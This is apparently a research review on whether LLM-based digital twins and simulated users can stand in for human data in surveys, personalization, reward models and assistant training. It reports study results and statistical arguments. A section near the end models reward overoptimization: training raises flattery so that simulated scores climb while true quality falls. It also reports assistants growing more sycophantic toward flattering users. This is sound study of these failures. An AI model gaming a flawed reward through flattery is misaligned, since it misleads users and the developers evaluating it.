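Digital twins ought to do better than demographic profiles, since they are built to capture what distinguishes one person from another. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* They define statistical substitutability as the extent to which a twin's predictions can reduce the human data needed for a valid estimate of a quantity chosen in advance. They assess it on four dimensions:

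- Aggregate fidelity: do the twins reproduce the human average or effect?
- Respondent-level signal: do they predict who is above or below the average for their condition?
- Recovery in a finite sample: can the people and predictions actually available deliver the saving, when the correlation itself has to be estimated?
- Stability across populations: does a correction learned from one group hold for another?

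They reconstructed 12 classic experiments with twins based on GPT-4.1-mini, using a dataset of 2,058 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. Five of the 12 show how weakly the first two dimensions are related. Effects are in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Human effect | Twin effect | Correlation within conditions | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (loss or gain wording) | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 0.0% |
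| Anchoring (a high or low number before an estimate) | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 | 0.0% |
| Sunk cost (money already spent or not) | −0.62 | 0.91 | 0.000 | 0.0% |
| Myside bias (a policy that favors one side or the other) | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.170 | 2.9% |
| Proportion dominance (98% or 500 lives) | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 | 6.7% |

The twins came close to the human framing effect but did not help predict which people would differ from the others in their condition. In the proportion experiment, they got the direction of the effect wrong, yet their predictions were more useful there than in any of the other 11 experiments. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028, and in ten of them the twins would reduce the human sample needed by less than 1%.

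Wang and colleagues then tested whether twins could make up the shortfall in a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned participants. This requires a squared correlation above 0.10, or a correlation above about 0.32, and none of the 12 experiments reached it. The twins failed to make up the shortfall in all 500 random trials for each experiment.

In a smaller hypothetical study, with 114 of 128 planned participants, the proportion experiment passed the test in 18% of trials. The true correlation was 0.26 and the test required about 0.33, so a trial could pass only if its small sample overstated the correlation. Among the trials that passed, the variance fell by 2.9%, but making up for the 14 missing people would have required a drop of about 11%. A researcher who uses the same small sample to decide whether the twins are good enough will sometimes wrongly conclude that they are.

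The 12 experiments may have been an unfair test of the twins, because a person's profile is little help in predicting their susceptibility to anchoring. So Wang and colleagues added a study in which 1,056 American partisans had rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. Each side greatly overestimated the other's hostility. A person's party is directly relevant to these ratings, and the correlations were higher, up to 0.22 for GPT-5.4. The best-case saving was still only 6.9%, for Qwen3.8-27B.

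That best case assumes that the researcher knows the right weight. When Wang and colleagues estimated the weight from 115 people, the result was less precise than human answers alone for all six models. The variance rose by 1% for GPT-4.1-mini, 8% for GPT-5.4 and far more for Llama 4 Scout. Most researchers would probably lose less precision, because Wang and colleagues took the correction from one group of partisans and applied it to predictions for another. An error in the weight is multiplied by the difference between the groups' average predictions, which is close to zero when both groups come from the same population.

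Correction can also make a useless simulation look good. Llama 3.1 8B's predictions had a correlation of only 0.02 with people's answers, and its raw estimates were off by 75 points on average. A correction based on 500 people reduced the average error to 7 points. That improvement came entirely from the human answers, which would have given more precise estimates without the model.

This evidence covers one set of twins, based on a model from 2025, and one political study. Better twins may save more. But the savings exclude the cost of asking each person 500 questions to build their twin, so building twins this way makes sense only if researchers reuse them many times.

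### Using a predicted direction

Simulations predict the direction of an effect better than they predict individuals, and a researcher can use the predicted direction without making a test less valid. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing* proposes doing this with asymmetric tests. An ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level allows a 2.5% chance of a false positive in each direction. An asymmetric test might allow 4% in the direction the simulation predicts and 1% in the other, so the total stays at 5% even if the simulation is uninformative.

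In a study designed for 80% power, this split saves 14% of the participants if the prediction is right. If it is wrong, the smaller study has only 60% power. With predictions that are right 80% of the time, the average power is 76%, and an ordinary test would need about 6% more people to match it. This gain is roughly as large as that from the best twins, and it requires no information about individuals. The researcher has to fix the split before seeing any human data. Her own hunch would work equally well if it were right as often as the simulated prediction.

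### Why confirmatory research needs the correction

Hullman and colleagues separate exploratory research, which looks for promising hypotheses and designs, from confirmatory research, which tests whether a hypothesis holds for people. They accept uncorrected simulations for many exploratory tasks. For confirmatory research, they reject the common practice of "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers show that a model matches people in some studies and then treat its answers as human answers in a related study.

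Their argument relies on two conditions from an econometric framework by Ludwig and colleagues. First, the tested scenarios must not be in the model's training data. Second, the model's errors must not be related to the variables being studied. Suppose members of two parties both donate $50 on average, and a model predicts $52 for one party and $48 for the other. Its average error is zero, and each prediction is only 4% off, but a study using these predictions would report a false $4 difference between the parties.

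High accuracy doesn't rule this out. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model labeled 90% of cases correctly, yet an analysis of those labels was biased by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To show that the second condition holds, a researcher would need human answers to the question under study, which would make the simulation unnecessary.

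Correction avoids both conditions but has its own:

- The people and the pool must come from the same population, or the researcher must reweight them to match. If the city had asked four students, the gap between 7 and 6 might reflect how students differ from other residents, and subtracting half of it would not correct for luck.
- The model must not have learned from the answers used to correct it. A team that fine-tunes a model on a small pilot, as Choi and colleagues did, needs other people's answers for the correction.
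- There must be enough human answers. The guarantees hold for large samples, and estimates for small subgroups can be unstable.
- The human answers must be sound. The method doesn't correct for people who refuse to take part, or for bots that fill in online surveys.

Hullman and colleagues also suggest that a researcher who has enough human data to estimate the bias reliably may be just as happy to use those data alone. When the savings are only a few percent, she usually should use the human data alone, except in very large or expensive studies, such as health trials, where 3% of the budget is a lot of money.

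### The case for treating simulations as interchangeable

Some arguments for treating simulated answers as human are weak. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) counts extra simulated answers as extra statistical power. By its formula, a study has 52% power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with 100 respondents and would have 98% with 400. But that is the power to detect an effect in the model, and people may not show the same effect.

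Kozlowski and Evans have a better argument, as described by Hullman and colleagues. Correction requires human answers, which nobody can collect about past attitudes or from experiments too harmful to run on people. Requiring correction would therefore rule out using simulations for these questions. Researchers also routinely generalize from students or online volunteers to everyone else without proving that the two groups are alike, so it can seem arbitrary to demand proof only for simulations.

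Manning and Horton show how validation can support a statistical guarantee. A researcher first defines a complete family of scenarios, such as every version of a bargaining game with certain numbers of players and budgets. She then has people play a random sample of them. She uses part of the sample to choose the best prompt and the rest to measure how well the model predicts people's choices. Because the sample is random, the measured accuracy applies to the whole family, with a confidence interval, even if the model memorized some of the scenarios.

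This meets the first of the two conditions but not the second. The guarantee covers average accuracy across the family of games, so the model can still be badly wrong about one game, or wrong in a way that distorts a comparison between groups. That is enough for forecasting behavior in hundreds of similar games, if the researcher can accept a known average error, but not for confirming that a particular rule change makes people more generous.

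The approach also covers only some of the cases that interest Kozlowski and Evans. A researcher studying public opinion in the 1970s could treat the surviving polls as the family, test the model on a random sample of their questions, and use it for the rest. For a period before polling, the researcher has no polls to sample from, so the accuracy of a simulated answer remains unknown.

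## Personalization and individual reward models

Personalization consists entirely of predicting individuals, whereas weak individual predictions only reduce the savings when simulated answers supplement a human sample. Suppose users of a writing assistant rate how blunt they want its feedback to be, from 0 to 10. The average is 5, but Ana wants an 8 and Ben wants a 3. An assistant that predicts 5 for everyone gets the average right but doesn't personalize its feedback. To do that, it needs to predict how far each person is from the average, which is +3 for Ana and −2 for Ben.

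### How a good score can hide a lack of personalization

Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it picks the reply that people preferred. Suppose everyone agrees on 70% of the comparisons, and users are evenly split on the rest. A model that is right whenever people agree and guesses otherwise scores

70% + 30% × ½ = 85%.

This model has no information about any user. A model that was also right on three quarters of the contested comparisons would be useful for personalization, but its overall score would be only 7.5 points higher, at 92.5%. A developer can see this difference clearly only by scoring the contested comparisons separately.

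The same thing happens with digital twins. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* covers 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. The 1,784 participants answered the same questions as their twins. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between a twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. The correlation is calculated across people for each outcome, then averaged.

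| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, answers from the model | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers. All the personal data together added only 1.4 percentage points. The data improved the correlation more clearly, from 0.08 to 0.20, though that is still low. The model without personal information reached 0.08 because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question and the model's answers varied with the version. Part of the twins' 0.20 may therefore come from these different versions rather than from information about the person.

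### When a prediction is better than the average

A personalized prediction should at least be closer to the user's real preference than the item mean is. For one question, let *A* be the standard deviation of people's true deviations, *P* the standard deviation of the predicted ones, and *r* the correlation between the two. If the predictions are right on average, their mean squared error is

*A*² − 2*rAP* + *P*².

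Predicting the item mean for everyone gives an error of *A*². The personalized prediction is better only if *P*² is smaller than 2*rAP*, which means

*r* > ½ × *P*/*A*.

The correlation has to exceed half the ratio of the predicted spread to the human spread. It must be above 0.5 if predictions vary as much as people do, but only above 0.25 if they vary half as much. The threshold is lower for predictions that vary less because they stay closer to the average, so they add less error when they fall on the wrong side of it.

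Suppose users' preferences for blunt feedback have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the predictions have a standard deviation of 1.26, or 63% as much. The predictions are then more accurate than assuming the average for everyone only if their correlation with users' actual preferences is above 0.32. At 0.21, which is typical of digital twins, the typical error is 2.13 points, compared with 2.00 for assuming the average, so users would be slightly better off if the assistant ignored their profiles.

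The developer can prevent this harm by shrinking the predictions toward the mean, multiplying every predicted deviation by the same number below 1. The best multiplier is *rA*/*P*, the same weight a researcher would use to combine simulated and human answers. In the example it is one third, so a predicted deviation of +3 becomes +1. The squared error falls to *A*²(1 − *r*²), which is never more than the error from predicting the average for everyone. But the typical miss is still 1.96 points, only 2% smaller than with that average prediction.

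### Choosing the right side of the average

Many applications need less than the exact deviation. The writing assistant may offer only two styles, one blunter than average and one gentler, so it only has to know which side of the average a user is on. If true and predicted deviations follow bell curves, the chance of choosing the right side is

½ + arcsin(*r*)/π.

The formula has a geometric derivation in which each person is an arrow pointing in a random direction on a flat surface. The true and predicted deviations are how far the arrow reaches along two lines, and their correlation *r* is the cosine of the angle θ between those lines. The deviations have opposite signs only when the arrow falls into one of two wedges, each with angle θ. Together the wedges cover θ/π of all directions, so the disagreement rate is arccos(*r*)/π.

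| Correlation | Chance of choosing the right side |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.21 | 57% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.71 | 75% |

Shrinking the predictions makes no difference here, because it never changes their sign.

The same formula applies to contested comparisons between two replies. If users are evenly split, the average favors neither reply, so each user's choice depends only on her deviation from that average. At a correlation of 0.21, the reward model from the earlier example would get 57% of the contested comparisons right, and its overall score would rise from 85% to 87%.

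A correlation of 0.71 is harder to reach when people's answers are less stable. Ahn and colleagues estimated stability from 49 questions that about 2,000 Americans answered twice, roughly four weeks apart. The stable part accounted for 61.2% of the variance in deviations. The retest ceiling on the correlation is the square root of 0.612, or 0.78, and a predictor at that ceiling would predict the right side 79% of the time. To reach 75%, a predictor would need a correlation of 0.71, which means explaining half of all the variance, or more than four fifths of the stable part.

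A person's earlier answer doesn't reach 75% either. Because it also contains noise, it correlates only 0.61 with the later answer and would fall on the same side about 71% of the time. A developer who promises to predict individual choices with 75% accuracy on questions like these would have to do better than asking the person once and repeating the answer.

Noise is not the main reason twins do badly, though. If the target were a person's settled view instead of her answer on one occasion, a correlation of 0.21 would rise to 0.27, and the chance of choosing the right side would rise only from 57% to 59%.

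### What simulations capture about individuals

Ahn and colleagues used four public datasets to score simulations that other researchers had built. The Megastudy is the 19-study project described above. Twin-2K-500 is the earlier survey of the same pool of people, who answered some of its questions twice. SocSci210 contains 210 social science experiments, 40 of which were held out from training. The fourth dataset combines the American National Election Studies with GPT-3's predictions from Argyle and colleagues.

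The last two columns below apply the squared-error requirement to their results. The values in these columns are approximate because the spread is a median over questions, while the correlation pools all the questions in a dataset.

| Dataset | Model | Deviation variance explained | Correlation | Spread relative to people | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 4.4% | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
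| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 5.3% | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 1.8% | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Election studies | GPT-3 | 10.8% | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

All four simulations fall short. GPT-3 has the highest correlation but must meet the strictest requirement, because its answers varied as much as people's. Ahn and colleagues reached the same conclusion by comparing accuracy directly, mostly using absolute rather than squared error. In every dataset, predicting the average answer of the other participants was more accurate than the simulation, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale.

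That baseline has an advantage because it uses other people's answers to the same question, which the simulations mostly did not. It can't be computed for a question nobody has answered. But a company with many users usually has answers from other users or can collect them cheaply, so the comparison is fair for personalization.

In the Twin-2K-500 data, the twins mostly missed people's stable differences on particular questions. These differences made up 54.8% of the variance in deviations, while a general tendency to answer higher or lower than others made up 6.4% and noise the remaining 38.8%. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendency but only about a tenth of the question-specific part. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of that part, so much of it is predictable from the right data.

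This matters for reward models because a user's general tendency shifts the scores of both replies equally, so it cancels out when the two are compared. Only question-specific differences can change the user's choice, and the twins capture those worst. Survey answers aren't the same as preferences between AI replies, so the exact proportions may differ.

### Richer profiles, newer models and fine-tuning

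Adding information about the person helps only a little. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero explained 0.1% of the variance in deviations with an empty profile, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record of more than 500 answers. At the default temperature, it explained 3.1% with the full record, and GPT-5, DeepSeek and two Gemini models explained between 2.2% and 3.4%.

The records contain predictive information that the twins did not capture. Ahn and colleagues fitted ridge regression, a conventional statistical model, to the same records. They used other participants' answers to the target question to estimate how each recorded fact relates to the deviation. The regression explained 9.0% of the variance in the Megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models. Even the Twin-2K-500 result corresponds to a correlation of 0.39 and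 a 63% chance of correctly predicting the direction of the deviation.

Fine-tuning sometimes made predictions worse. When the Megastudy fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the spread of the model's predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread. This raised the correlation with people's deviations needed to beat the average from 0.32 to 0.47, but the actual correlation fell from 0.21 to 0.15. The model also recovered less than half as much of the question-specific part as before.

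In SocSci210, a fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of the variance on the studies in its training data but only 0.7% on held-out studies, where an untuned GPT-4o-mini explained 1.8%. Fine-tuning thus seems to help most with questions that other people have already answered in the training data. It could help a company predict the same few preferences for every new user, such as how long replies should be, but it doesn't give the company a general model of each user.

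### Why high self-consistency scores don't conflict with weak correlations

A well-known result seems to contradict this. In the 2024 version of their study, Park and colleagues reported that simulations based on two-hour interviews reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This does not show that the simulations captured 85% of what makes each person different.

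But predictions can score above zero without distinguishing between individuals. The later version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, also reports the score from predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone.

| Prediction | Agreement with people's answers | Relative to people's self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
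| Simulation from an interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from an interview and a survey | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A method without any personal information scores 75%. The baseline is even higher on the Twin-2K-500 questions. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the original evaluation of those twins, the twins reached 89.0% of people's self-consistency, while predicting the item mean for everyone reached 92.6%. So a score of 85% or 89% relative to self-consistency is compatible with a correlation of 0.2 across people. The 2024 study also reported a much higher correlation, but *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* points out that it was calculated across questions for each participant, so predicting the item mean for everyone can score well on it too.

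Part of the difference is real, however. The best simulations in the later version did personalize. They beat guessing the most common answer by 13.5 points, which is about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. On questions with ordered answers, their estimated correlation with people's answers was 0.64, and their answers varied 87% as much as people's. If that correlation compares people within each question, it is well above the 0.44 needed to beat predicting the average answer.

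The most likely reason is that their information was more closely related to the questions. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion, work and family, which people also discuss in a long interview about their lives. Park and colleagues removed questions that duplicated the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answers to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, if someone says she is a full-time student, a model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work.

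The same participants also played five games for real money, which tested how generous, trusting and cooperative they were. This set of prompted simulations did well on opinions, but none of them predicted people's choices in the games reliably better than the sample average did, even with an interview and a survey to work from. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for the most detailed simulation, 0.27 for the one given only demographics, and 0.28 when the sample average was used as the prediction for everyone.

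### How developers build individual reward models

An individual reward model's score for a reply is the average score plus a personal deviation. The deviation changes the choice between two replies only if it outweighs the difference in their average scores.

There are two main ways to supply the information about the user. The first is to write it as text for a language model to use when scoring replies. In SynthesizeMe, a language model proposes explanations for a user's past choices, tests them, and turns them into a written persona. In P-GenRM, the model writes a persona and scoring criteria suited to the situation before scoring replies.

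The second way is to represent the user by a list of numbers, which the developer adjusts until the reward model predicts her choices well, without anyone having to describe her preferences. Most users have made only a few comparisons, so developers often build each user's numbers from a small set of components that all users share. Some methods skip the reward model and train the assistant on each user's preferences. Others combine several models, each trained for a different quality.

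Evaluating these systems is difficult because few datasets record which person made which choice. On Personalized RewardBench, the best reward model chose correctly in 75.94% of cases. But each pair in the benchmark was constructed to contain one reply that suits a user's preferences and one that doesn't, and no user chose between them. The score measures how well a model recognizes a reply written to suit a known preference, which is easier than predicting what a person would pick. If the bell-curve formula applied, 75.94% would imply a correlation of 0.73, higher than the 0.61 between people's repeated answers in Twin-2K-500. The constructed preferences are probably much more consistent than real ones.

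### Personalized models tested on their own users

The best evidence from real users comes from Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries had rated language models' replies and described how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later, 530 of them returned and talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- Generic: Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with no additional training.
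- Prompted: Llama in its 8B or 70B size, with the user's demographics in the prompt, in half the cases accompanied by a summary of her preferences and earlier conversations.
- Pooled: the small model, fine-tuned on all the participants' ratings together.
- Personalized: the small model, fine-tuned on the same ratings but with a learned set of numbers for each user.

Each participant held four rounds of conversations, on topics such as her values or something controversial, and compared all four models in each round.

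| Model | Chosen after the first reply | Rating compared with generic (0–100 scale) | Weekly price compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Training on human ratings clearly helped, but three quarters of the gain came from the pooled ratings. Adapting the model to the individual added only 1.5 points out of 100, and after full conversations, people did not rank the personalized model first significantly more often than the pooled one. If users returned to the same topics as in 2023, the pooled model may already have learned the preferences of people who ask about those topics, which would make the benefit of personalization look smaller.

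Putting the profile in the prompt was worse than having no profile. Much of the gap was due to the length of the replies. The prompted models' first replies averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 355 for the fine-tuned ones, and each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. After Kirk and colleagues accounted for length, the prompted models were no longer significantly less likely to be chosen or ranked first, and the personalized model still had an advantage over the generic one. These were small models with simple prompts, and a stronger model would probably make better use of a profile.

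### Simulated judgments of the same models

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with simulated users. GPT-4o played each participant, using their demographics and what they had written about their values and preferences. In one version, it received the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

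| Judge | Pairs of models in the right order | Favorite model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 25% |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 56% | 32.3% |
| Simulated user, participant's conversations | 61% | 40.1% |
| Participant's ratings compared with her own ranking | 79% | 68.8% |

The first column converts a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, into a share of pairs. The correlations were 0.11, 0.22 and 0.57.

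The bottom row compares two judgments that a person made in the same session, so it isn't a retest ceiling. People would probably agree with themselves less after a few weeks. Simulated users are still far below this same-session agreement. Judging by the reported odds, people ranked the personalized model first about a third of the time, so an item-mean baseline that named it as everyone's favorite would have been right about as often as the simulated users who held their own conversations. Simulated users who received the real transcripts did better, but a transcript can show them which conversation went well even if they know nothing about the person's tastes.

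Across the whole sample, however, the simulated estimates of the four models' strengths correlated 0.98 to 0.99 with the human estimates. A developer who only wanted to know whether fine-tuning beats prompting would have got the right answer from the simulations. They were less reliable on whether the personalized model beats the pooled one, since the simulated users who judged real transcripts preferred the pooled model.

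One cause of errors about individuals was the order in which GPT-4o received the models. Simulated users with their own conversations ranked the first model best in 44.9% of cases and the last model best in 7.2%. People ranked the model in each of the four positions best in 23% to 29% of cases. Kirk and colleagues randomized the order, so this bias mostly cancels in the overall comparison, but it can still produce the wrong favorite for a particular user.

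Simulated users also tended to bring up well-worn subjects such as remote work and universal basic income, while people brought up abortion, immigration to the UK and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Another language model scored users' messages from 1 to 10 for several qualities. Simulated users scored 3.4 for sycophancy, compared with 1.2 for people, and 2.3 for naturalness, compared with 7.3 for people.

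The assistant also tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply when a human user became more flattering, but less sycophantic when a simulated user did. A developer who tests a personalization method only on simulated users could therefore miss a tendency toward flattery that appears with real ones. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026 and the prompts were basic, so better simulated users are possible.

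### The case for personalizing anyway

The weak results mostly concern predictions from general information about a person. An assistant can often learn from better evidence, the user's own choices on similar matters. In Ahn and colleagues' data, an earlier answer to the same question recovered almost six times as much of the question-specific part as the twins did. The only method in *PRISM-X* that beat pooled training, and then only slightly, also learned from each user's own ratings.

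Stated preferences about AI also seem to last. When participants saw what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although 47% chose to edit it. Participants also rated methods that use explicit judgments and stated preferences as more acceptable than methods that infer preferences from things like chat history or psychological traits, with averages of 74 and 53 on a 100-point scale.

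Prediction from a profile is also much better on some topics than on others. On ten questions about people's own support for policies, the twins recovered about a quarter of the question-specific part. On 29 questions that weren't about support for policies, whether people's own or the public's, they recovered less than 1%. GPT-3's predictions explained 21% of the differences between people in ideology and 19% in party identification, but only 0.05% in patriotism. But a broad label such as "politics" is not a reliable way to tell how accurate predictions will be. In the Megastudy, correlations were lower than average for political outcomes and higher for personality and people's interactions with technology. A developer has to measure accuracy for each kind of preference she wants to predict.

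The information doesn't have to take long to collect, either. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, agreement with people's survey answers fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining 20%, about 24 minutes of a two-hour interview, therefore gave most of the benefit of the whole interview, at least on these topics.

Small improvements can be worthwhile when mistakes do little harm. An assistant has to choose some style for each reply, and being right 57% of the time is better than 50%. It can also personalize only when its prediction is strongest. At a correlation of 0.21, a prediction two standard deviations from the average is on the right side about 67% of the time, although only 5% of predictions are that extreme. This is accurate enough for suggesting a setting that the user can change, but not for deciding on a patient's behalf which treatment she would want,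 since an error could do serious harm and she may be unable to correct it.

### Users with the wrong profile

A profile can be wrong because it is outdated, because two people share an account, or because the model has inferred something false. The worst ordinary case is a profile that has no relation to the user at all, as if it belonged to someone else. The correlation is then zero, and the squared error is *A*² + *P*². For the writing assistant, the typical misses are:

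| Prediction | Correct profile | Someone else's profile |
|---|---|---|
| Average for everyone | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Unshrunk | 2.13 | 2.36 |
| Shrunk to one third | 1.96 | 2.04 |

A user with the wrong profile is worse off than if the assistant had no profile. Shrinking greatly reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. With the multiplier that is best for correct profiles, the squared error falls by *r*²*A*² for a user whose profile is right and rises by the same amount for a user whose profile is unrelated to her, so personalization helps users on average only if more than half of the profiles are right.

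Some people are more likely than others to get a poor profile. In the Megastudy, twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. The twins' answers were also closer to those of twins built from demographics alone than to the real person's. Someone who differs from others of her age, sex and party is likely to get replies meant for a typical member of her group. Richer information can reduce this problem. Simulations based on both an interview and a survey agreed with the person more often than with the demographic stereotype. The gap in accuracy between political groups also shrank from 7.9 points to 5.2, which is about the same as the gap in people's own consistency.

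The user may not notice the mistake, because a reply meant for someone else can still be fluent and helpful. It may also be hard to see in the overall score. If 5% of users have profiles that reduce accuracy on contested comparisons from 57% to 50%, the overall score in the earlier example falls by about a tenth of a percentage point. A developer can look for the problem by giving some users, with their consent, replies based on another person's profile. If those users like these replies as much as ones based on their own profiles, the system isn't using anything specific to them. Letting users see and correct their profiles would catch some of the remaining errors, although this is harder when the profile is a list of learned numbers.

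## Training AI systems on simulated users and preferences

An error in the simulated feedback used to train an assistant can affect everyone who uses it, whereas an error in one user's profile worsens replies only for that user. Training also searches for outputs that score well, so it tends to find the ones that the simulation overrates. Even if a simulation was accurate on the outputs developers used to validate it, it can be wrong about the ones that training later produces.

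Developers use simulated people in three roles:

| Role | What it supplies | What has to match people | Errors it can bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler | Which of two outputs a person would prefer | The share of people who prefer each output, including outputs that appear only later in training | Random mistakes, if there are many labels |
| Player | The user's side of a conversation | How people react to what the assistant does, especially to its mistakes | Differences in style that don't change what the assistant has to do |
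| Evaluator | A judgment of the finished assistant | The order of the candidates, or the real success rate if the assistant has to meet a fixed standard | For ranking, any inflation that is equal for all candidates |

A language model can do well as an evaluator but badly as a simulated user. *AutoSim* (2026) reports a test of both roles in conversational search, where people find documents by talking to a system. When the model judged which passages were relevant, its judgments in the best case ranked more than 95% of pairs of search systems in the same order as assessments by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. When it played the user, its messages averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for real users, and its queries almost never retrieved the passages that a real user's queries did.

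### From AlpacaFarm to simulated conversations

AlpacaFarm, an influential early system released by Yann Dubois and colleagues in 2023, let researchers test training methods cheaply by using language models instead of crowdworkers to compare pairs of replies. The methods ranked in nearly the same order with simulated labels as with human ones. To get realistic results, Dubois and colleagues had to make the simulated labelers less consistent by mixing several models and prompts and flipping a quarter of the labels at random. With a single consistent labeler, the simulation did not reproduce a problem that occurs with human labels, in which further training keeps raising the reward model's score while the outputs get worse.

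Much of the research in 2026 concerns whole conversations. The assistant talks to a simulated user many times, and training makes the kinds of replies that earned high scores more likely. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual simulated user as an ordinary assistant model prompted to act like a person. A separate language model often scores the replies, so the simulated user and the scoring model can fail independently.

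### What selection does to random error

Suppose a developer generates 16 replies and shows the user the one with the highest simulated score. Suppose also that simulated and true scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.2, about what digital twins achieve when predicting individuals. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen reply's simulated score is that far above a typical reply's. Its true score is on average only 0.2 × 1.77 = 0.35 standard deviations higher, and about 36% of the time the chosen reply is worse than a typical one.

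With 1,000 candidates, the apparent gain rises to 3.24 and the real gain to 0.65. The developer overestimates the gain by more as the number of candidates grows, but the average user still benefits.

Training can also average random errors out, given enough labels. Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B, and a labeler flips a quarter of the answers at random. A then gets 55% of the labels. It still wins, but by half the margin, so the developer needs about four times as many labels to be equally sure of it. Flipping a fraction *e* of the labels multiplies the number needed by roughly

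1 / (1 − 2*e*)².

Even if 40% of the labels are flipped, collecting 25 times as many makes up for the errors, which may be affordable when each label costs almost nothing. This works only if the errors are random, because extra labels can't reduce a bias they all share.

### What optimization does to systematic error

Let each reply have a quality *q* and an amount of flattery *f*. People value the reply at *q* − 0.2*f*, because flattery mildly annoys them, while the simulation values it at *q* + 0.3*f*. In the validation data, *q* and *f* are independent and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.3. Flattery varies so little there that the disagreement hardly matters, and the true and simulated values correlate at

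(1 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.09) / √(1.0036 × 1.0081) ≈ 0.99.

A developer would have every reason to trust this simulation. But quality is hard to improve beyond some point, whereas adding flattery is easy, so training might proceed like this:

| Stage of training | Rise in *q* | Rise in *f* | Change in simulated value | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.86 | +0.76 |
| Middle | 1 | 2 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
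| Late | 1 | 10 | +4 | −1 |

The simulated value rises throughout training, while the true value rises and then falls until the assistant is worse than when it started. This is reward overoptimization, which AlpacaFarm's noisy labelers reproduced.

The same simulation would be nearly perfect for choosing the best of 16 replies like those in the validation data. Those replies differ so little in flattery that the real gain would be 1.75 standard deviations, almost the whole apparent gain. A simulation with a correlation of 0.99 can therefore be safe for selecting replies but disastrous for training, while one with a correlation of 0.2 and purely random errors is weak but harmless on average.

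The late-stage replies contain 33 standard deviations more flattery than the average validation reply, so collecting more validation data of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. A fidelity requirement for training has to cover the outputs the trained system will produce. Those outputs don't exist when the developer writes the requirement, so the developer has to require new human judgments as training proceeds.

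### Assistants trained with different simulated users

Suh and colleagues tested how much the choice of simulated user matters by training copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, that differed only in the simulated user they practiced with. The same two language models scored every conversation. The main simulated users were all built from a single larger model. The simplest was prompted to play a user with a certain goal. The second began with a real user's opening message, and the third was given a persona, such as an impatient user. For the fourth, Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the larger model on the user messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

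Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person worked with two of the assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply each time. They also used WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests in which language models check the replies against a list of requirements.

| Simulated user in training | Wins over the initial assistant, human judges | Wins over the initial assistant, WildBench |
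|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing, real opening message | not tested | 59.9% |
| Role-playing with personas | not tested | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on human messages | 58.1% | 68.4% |

The results from human judges have a margin of error of about four points, so they show no clear benefit from training with the role-playing simulated user. In 57.3% of comparisons, people preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulated user to the one trained with the role-playing one.

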